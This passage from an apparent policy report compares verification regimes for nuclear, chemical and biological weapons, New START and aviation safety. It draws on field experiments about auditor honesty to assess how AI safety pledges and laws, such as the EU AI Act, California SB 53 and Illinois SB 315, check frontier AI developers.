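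The IAEA has even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began first. According to Libnanews, the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to a November report described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is weaker than a finding that Iran had diverted some.

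On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suggested that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors' reports on the damage could help an attacker plan another strike, an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But a government that had moved the uranium to a secret site would also refuse, so the refusal is weak evidence of what Iran has done.

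Remote measurement fills part of the gap. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites since June 2025. Satellites detect construction well but could easily miss a few hundred kilograms of uranium, which would fit in a lorry.

### Chemical weapons

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of them. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants to check that the weapons went in and did not come out. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

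Inspectors also visit civilian industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Companies report their production to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to visit each of the roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection once, but inspectors go much more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

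As far as the public record shows, these visits have never uncovered a weapons programme. That could be because no companies were helping to make weapons, because the inspections deterred some that would have, or because inspectors missed those that were, and the record is consistent with all three.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified that all 27 no longer exist. The declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. Yet the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) concludes that, after more than 12 years of work, Syria's declaration still cannot be considered accurate and complete.

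The OPCW had suspected this from early on. From 2014 its staff compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and reported 26 unresolved issues. Syria had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of possibly undeclared chemicals and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than two years after the declared chemicals had left the country.

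Inspectors found the hidden weapons because the government changed. After Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors documents and access to witnesses and sites. In May 2026 a team visited several undeclared sites and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Russia, an ally of the old government, questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

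Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Assad's chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place, and both sides postponed an inspection because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

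OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes this episode and says that Syria has opened an investigation. The episode could be a cover-up or an ordinary mistake by soldiers clearing out old metal. In either case, the five-month delay deprived the inspectors of the best evidence.

### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, although on paper the procedure is a strong way to deal with undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse an inspection. Under the convention's "red light" rule, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours.

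The accuser has a lot to lose. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the source may then disappear. The accused state has several days to prepare the site before inspectors get inside, and it can misuse managed access to hide evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state can claim innocence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return.

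Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking questions in private or, after an alleged attack, supporting a fact-finding mission that makes no formal accusation. These missions investigated many alleged attacks in Syria, but their job was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not to search the country for stockpiles.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties and argues that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support. But nobody has challenged a state without a powerful protector either, so protection can't be the whole explanation. A protector would also struggle to find the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. Its support probably matters more afterwards, when the Security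 Council decides how to respond to the results and Russia can veto any punishment.

The right to demand an inspection might still deter some cheating. For example, a government might close a suspicious laboratory after another state privately warned that it might demand an inspection. Such exchanges are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they happen. But the longer the right goes unused, the less a potential cheat has to fear from it.

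The OPCW often cannot act without a request. In March 2026 its director-general called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern. But he said that no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides no way to check compliance. Parties can send each other annual forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the forms. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, and later Russia, has been one of five countries with a veto.

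The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the convention gave them no right to visit the site, and some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

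Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Wasil and colleagues treat the case as a failure of relying on self-reports. That seems right, although routine inspections might also have missed the programme.

In the early 1990s the Soviet Union and then Russia allowed British and American experts to visit suspected biological weapons sites. The experts toured four institutes in January 1991, having learned what to look for from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet defector. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, including a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts offered innocent explanations and kept them out of some rooms. The visits strengthened suspicions but did not settle whether the work was military. Russia never opened its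 main military laboratories, and the visits soon ended.

Inspectors did better in Iraq, where they had much stronger powers. Because a few cells can grow into a large stock of biological weapons, United Nations inspectors tracked the growth medium used to feed the cells. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not explain what had happened to about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after months of questions, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

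In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and admit occasional visits, some to sites chosen at random. It would also have let a party request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

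American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A secret programme can use ordinary fermenters in a small building and clean them before inspectors arrive, and thousands of legitimate laboratories own the same equipment. The officials also feared that visits would reveal secrets from drug companies and biodefence research. Supporters, including most European governments, replied that inspectors could compare declarations with other evidence, that a right to investigate would help when suspicions arose, and that managed access would protect secrets.

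Inspections can deter cheating without catching most of it, so the objection about detection is weaker than it looks. The draft protocol's more serious weakness was that visits would have gone to declared laboratories, while a secret programme would probably be somewhere else. Only an investigation requested by another state could have reached it, and the history of challenge inspections suggests that states might never have requested one. The protocol would probably have been more useful for building a picture of normal activity than for catching another Soviet programme.

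The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating again, through a working group that must cover seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and report to a review conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says that the group had only five days of negotiations left after its August 2026 session. Delegations had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but still disagreed strongly about trade controls on biological materials. An agreement that creates inspectors looks unlikely in the time available.

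Accusations are hard to settle without inspectors. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States and its allies were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) notes that he offered no documented evidence. The accused governments cannot invite an international inspectorate to check the claim, because the convention, which has 189 parties, never created one.

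### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries could inspect each other, which is normal for bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 per cent of inspection arrangements in such treaties used the parties' own inspectors.

Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, each with its location and an identification number. They also notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each side could check many of the reported movements by satellite, and each had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

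Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so inspectors had to count them on site. Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened it and let them count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

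Inspecting just one missile per visit can give inspectors a good chance of catching widespread cheating. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, and inspectors picked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding a violation within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96 per cent chance within three years. A few extra warheads on a single missile would be much harder to find, but they would make little difference to a force of 1,550 warheads.

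Inspections under New START could settle how many warheads a missile carried, but not disputes about what the treaty's words meant. The United States stopped counting some launchers and bombers after converting them so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia objected that these conversions did not meet the treaty's rules. It said the United States should still have counted 101 items, including 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026).

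Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the US State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing to restart them, and the next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but they stopped exchanging data, so American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. Each side had to rely on the other's assurances and on its own satellites and spies.

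The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but President Donald Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that both sides saw a need for talks soon. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying that no dialogue was taking place.

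Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Nothing has replaced New START's limits or its inspections. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's weapons almost six years before the limits ended, because of a pandemic and a war, and neither had caught the other with too many warheads.

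### Aviation safety audits

States have accepted much more open checking of civil aviation. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, governments supervise their own airlines, pilots and aircraft according to common standards. A government that departs from a standard must tell the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). For decades ICAO largely relied on these self-reports, but many governments did not send them.

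The first pressure for audits came from outside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 1992 the United States began to assess whether other countries supervised their airlines properly. If a country failed, its airlines could not add flights to American airports. Many governments preferred one international audit to separate audits by foreign governments. ICAO began voluntary, confidential audits in 1996, and these found many weaknesses. In 1998 its members agreed to make audits regular and compulsory for every state from 1999.

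The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made its audit results public gradually. At first it sent other governments only a summary of each audit. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish results with each state's consent, and that from March 2008 it would name the states that had not consented. Refusing consent then became embarrassing in itself. Anyone can now look up a country's score on ICAO's website.

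ICAO's auditors examine the national aviation authority, not the airlines. They ask several hundred standard questions, such as whether the country has enough qualified inspectors and whether it checks an airline before licensing it. The government must support its answers with documents and records. The score is the share of applicable questions answered satisfactorily, so 560 out of 800 would be 70 per cent. The government must then submit a plan to correct the problems. If the auditors find a serious risk and the government doesn't correct it quickly, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

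The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground aircraft, but other governments can act on its findings. After an ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious problems with how Thailand licensed airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a significant safety concern that June. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The audit led to these changes largely because Thai airlines needed permission to land in other countries.

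Aviation safety audits would be hard to copy in arms control. An audit of pilot licensing reveals few military secrets, and most governments with poor results are short of inspectors and money, so they have less reason to hide the problem than a state with a secret weapons programme. Airlines also lose business quickly if foreign governments distrust their regulator, whereas North Korea was willing to bear years of isolation to build nuclear weapons.

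Aviation auditors can miss deliberate fraud too, because they mainly see the authority's own records. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister announced that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had suspect licences, many because someone else had apparently sat their exams. Pakistan later cleared many of the pilots. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing that September, but a Pakistani government inquiry, not an ICAO audit, had uncovered the problem.

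## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest, and on whether honest audits change behaviour, comes from domestic regulators. They can assign inspectors to a random group of factories or taxpayers and compare it with the rest, which nobody can do with treaties.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of outside audits for plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and negotiated the fee. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent an annual report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. By 2009 auditors, plants and the regulator agreed that the reported figures were unreliable, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*,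 a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

Auditors had little reason to measure carefully. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests. An auditor who reported a violation also risked losing the client.

The regulator asked economists to help it reform the system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial that followed. The economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

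| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | A second team repeated 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |

The second team came from independent engineering colleges and used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors. Auditors knew that the team might repeat their readings, but not when. For the research, similar teams also took measurements at some plants under the old system, and at every plant a year after the new system began. Duflo and colleagues could therefore check directly whether an auditor had told the truth, which is rarely possible.

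The old system missed most plants that exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, but 59 per cent were. Out of 100 plants, 93 would have passed, and more than half of those (at least 52) would have been over the limit.

Auditors also reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, but the repeat measurements put only 19 per cent in that narrow range. Japan's false whale lengths clustered in the same way.

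Auditors reported much higher pollution under the new system. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of reports in the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, compared with about 6 per cent in the new one. Readings still clustered a little below the limit, but much less than before. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

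The plants then polluted less. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another). Water pollution, one of the regulator's main priorities, fell by more. The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, probably because a truthful report exposed them to the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit. These penalties included temporarily cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which happened to almost 10 per cent of plants in the year before the trial.

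The experiment is unusually strong evidence that the changes as a whole worked, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary. Every plant in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, central payment and repeat measurements. The fee also nearly doubled, from 24,000 to 45,000 rupees, so an auditor who had skipped tests at the old fee could afford to do them at the new one. Extra pay for accuracy started a year later, but for everyone in the new system, so there was no randomised comparison for that either. To separate these effects, researchers would have to make different changes for different groups of plants.

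In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors and provide for their random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. With random assignment alone, a plant can't choose a lenient auditor, but an underpaid auditor could still invent readings.

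### Why more inspections did little

A regulator can also send its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial with the Gujarat regulator. The trial doubled the rate of inspections at one group of plants, but the extra visits had to go to plants picked at random instead of plants the regulator suspected. Compliance rose only slightly.

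Only extreme violators in Gujarat risked severe penalties, and the random visits found fewer of them than the regulator's own visits did. Most plants therefore had little reason to fear a visit, so this need not contradict the deterrence condition.

The regulator was already concentrating its inspections on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 plants are dirty enough to risk closure. If the regulator adds 100 visits at random, about 10 will go to these plants, but if it has even a rough idea of which plants they are, it might send 30 of them there.

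Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. That figure comes from simulations with a statistical model, because the trial did not include a group of plants that received extra targeted visits. The model assumes that the regulator chooses plants to reduce pollution as much as possible, which would be a poor assumption if inspectors were corrupt. The regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

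*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on American workplaces, reports that inspections assigned at random by the federal safety agency, OSHA, led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. It also estimates that OSHA could prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost, if it used machine learning to choose those where an inspection would help most. This estimate comes from a simulation, but it supports the view that where inspectors go can matter as much as how often they go.

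The results from Gujarat suggest that international inspectorates may give up a lot of deterrence by checking all parties equally. An inspectorate can instead choose the sites it finds most suspicious, and still follow the game theorists' advice to be unpredictable by choosing the dates at random.

### Danish tax returns

Unlike most treaty bodies, tax authorities can compare self-reports with other records, because employers and banks also report much of what taxpayers earn. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) used an experiment in Denmark to study how much difference this makes. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of about 43,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

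According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Danish taxpayers hid only 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties also reported, but 37 per cent of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so the average evasion rate was only about 2 per cent (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 37), and close to nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the 5 per cent that nobody else reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the working paper's publisher, NBER, says that third-party reporting explains the low rate of tax evasion in rich countries better than taxpayers' morals do.

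The comparison between the two kinds of income was not itself randomised, so people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. The auditors probably also missed some cash income that left no record, so the true gap may be larger than the one they found.

The audits and letters were randomised, so the evidence about them is stronger. People who had been audited reported substantially more income the next year, apparently because they now thought they were more likely to be caught. The letters also raised self-reported income, and by more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. The letters are close to an ideal test of the deterrence condition because they varied the threatened chance of an audit while the penalties stayed the same.

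Third-party reports work best when the third party has no reason to go along with a false report. An employer that understates a worker's wages, for example, usually gives up a tax deduction. Treaty bodies sometimes have similar sources, such as the sales records of companies that export chemicals or equipment. A chip seller or cloud provider could report roughly how much computing power an AI developer had bought, although its records might not show what the developer used it for.

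### Factory audits across borders

The Gujarat results come from one Indian state with one regulator, so they might not hold elsewhere. Private audits of working conditions offer a partial check, because big brands commission them in many countries. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and fewer when the audit team had been to the factory before.

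This fits the pattern in Gujarat, but it is weaker evidence. Who paid for the audits was not randomly assigned, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others. No second team recounted the violations either, so a low count could mean a lenient auditor or a factory with few violations.

According to the abstract of *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, audit teams with less experience or training found fewer violations, as did all-male teams. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier summary of the research, adds that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not find significantly more. It recommends rotating auditors so that they don't become too close to long-term clients. Rotation has a drawback where the work is very technical, because a new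 team has to learn how the site operates.

### What could carry over to states and AI companies

J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms, adapted to local institutions, would produce similar results in other audit markets. That is plausible for restaurant hygiene or factory safety, where there are many sites and someone can repeat the inspection, but much less certain for states and AI companies.

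International inspectorates already have parts of the Gujarat system. Their members share the costs, and states don't choose their inspectors freely, although under IAEA safeguards they can reject individual ones. A second team could repeat many physical measurements, such as the weight of a container or the number of warheads on a missile, but the inspected state might refuse because a second visit gives outsiders another chance to learn its secrets.

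The regulator's response to a bad report is harder to copy in an international agreement. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could close them or turn off their electricity. No international body has that kind of power over a state, so more truthful inspections might give other governments better information without changing what the inspected state does.

For AI companies, the easiest parts to copy are a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work and a rule that the developer doesn't choose its auditor. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditing firms to draw from, while there are only a few frontier developers and not many people who can test their models. If only four teams were qualified and two had worked for the developer, the draw would be between the other two.

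Spot checks also deter auditors less when there are few results to check. If a second team repeats each reading with a probability of 20 per cent, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89 per cent chance that the team will check at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The chance is only 20 per cent for an auditor who invents one result in a single yearly report. Repeating every audit would solve this problem, but it would take about twice as many experts.

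Repeating an AI audit is also much harder than measuring a chimney again. The second team needs the same version of the model and the same software around it, and the developer may have changed both. Even then, two honest teams can get different results, because one may be better at drawing out what the model can do. In Gujarat, a large difference between an auditor's reading and the repeat reading was good evidence that the auditor had made his up, but a large difference between two model evaluations might be only weak evidence of dishonesty. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with the second team, even if both were wrong. Judgements about how a company manages risk are even harder to score.

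Someone also has to run the pool. The Gujarat regulator already had the legal power to require audits, and it received the reports and punished violators. No regulator does all of this for AI developers. Developers could set up a pool themselves, but they would jointly control its budget, and any of them could leave after a bad report. Such a pool would still be better than each company choosing its own auditor, because an auditor would no longer depend on one client.

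There are too few AI developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them, but researchers could randomise the audit teams instead. They could give many teams the same model with several planted flaws, tell a random half that the developer would choose who got the next contract, and count the flaws that each half reported. If the teams that depended on the developer reported fewer, that would be direct evidence that how AI companies choose and pay their auditors affects what the auditors report.

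## What AI safety pledges and laws require, and what public records show

AI safety commitments range from pledges that nobody checks to an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. These commitments differ in much the same ways as treaties do.

| | What the company reports | Who checks | What the checker can see | Consequence of failing | Status in December 2026 |
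|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Its own safety framework | Nobody | Published documents | None | Frameworks were due in February 2025 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire | Nobody | Published answers | None | Reports since April 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A framework, a report on each of its most capable models, serious incidents | The European Commission, and often outside evaluators | Documents and the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 |
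| California SB 53 | A framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | The state attorney general | No routine access | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | Auditors that meet state standards, if a company hires one | Depends on the audit | None for going without an audit | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | No routine access | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
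| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in California | An outside auditor, every year | All the materials it needs | Action by the attorney general | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing to the public | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not specified | None | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### Pledges that nobody checks

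In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. Signatories also have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all", so a company can comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

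A promise to publish a document is about the easiest kind to check, but some signatories didn't keep it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that the Chinese company Z.ai had no published framework, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Both had signed in Seoul (Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu). The index collected evidence until June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

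The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the Group of Seven agreed in 2023. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without auditing them. Because every company gets the same questions, the answers are easier to compare than press releases. However, a company can truthfully describe a procedure it has never used.

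### What the laws add

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, and bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the evaluators if a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Few people can do this work, so the second exception could matter a lot. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

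Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. These powers come closest to those of an international inspectorate, because they don't depend on a contract with the company. The Commission has had them for only four months, too short to judge how it will use them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely much more on self-reports. The largest developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies in its self-report can now face a penalty. No inspector routinely looks for such lies. Employees are the most likely to notice them, and SB 53 protects those who speak up. They can sue an employer that retaliates and recover their lawyers'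 fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Employee reporting is a fire alarm in Dai's sense, and probably a fairly good one, because staff see much that outsiders don't.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping its promise would delay a release and cost a company $50 million. If it is caught breaking the promise, it must delay the release anyway and pay a fine. With a fine of $1 million, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability above 98 per cent (50/51). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 8 per cent (50/650). Real penalties could be larger or smaller. California can fine a company for several violations at once, Europe may never impose the maximum, and a scandal might cost more than either fine. But American state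 fines alone look too small to deter a large developer with much to gain.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits. It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Disclosures to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have suitable experience, have access to all the materials it needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

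That is far better access than outsiders usually get, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois bill restricted financial links between developer and auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year also has a financial link to the developer, and a ban on owning shares in each other would not remove it.

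Illinois also tries to cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff, the AI equivalent of an undeclared warehouse. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Companies write these summaries themselves, so the rule makes them declare more but doesn't give the state a way to confirm that they have declared everything.

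California has instead started with the auditors. CIO Dive reports that on 9 September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. Neither law appears to oblige developers to hire an auditor. A developer could satisfy both states by choosing its Illinois auditor from California's registry, but neither state requires this.

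Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme would work, and legislators in Utah are considering mandatory audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said that the state was looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied in effect that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. He has a point, because even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against.

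### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

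The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* points out that under the accord, companies "should" set up the four layers. According to National Law Review, it includes no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or requirement to publish the results. It also puts no agency in charge and sets no penalties.

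Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a developer that hires an evaluator for a narrow set of tests and gets a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. The evaluator might even have helped design the controls it was testing. The problem is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in rules that favour established auditors.

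Who qualifies as an auditor is partly a political question. Eastland reports that administration officials have distrusted many of the best-placed evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If the government later decides to approve auditors, a political test could exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

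On 3 December the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. So a company may hire its auditor before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to apply.

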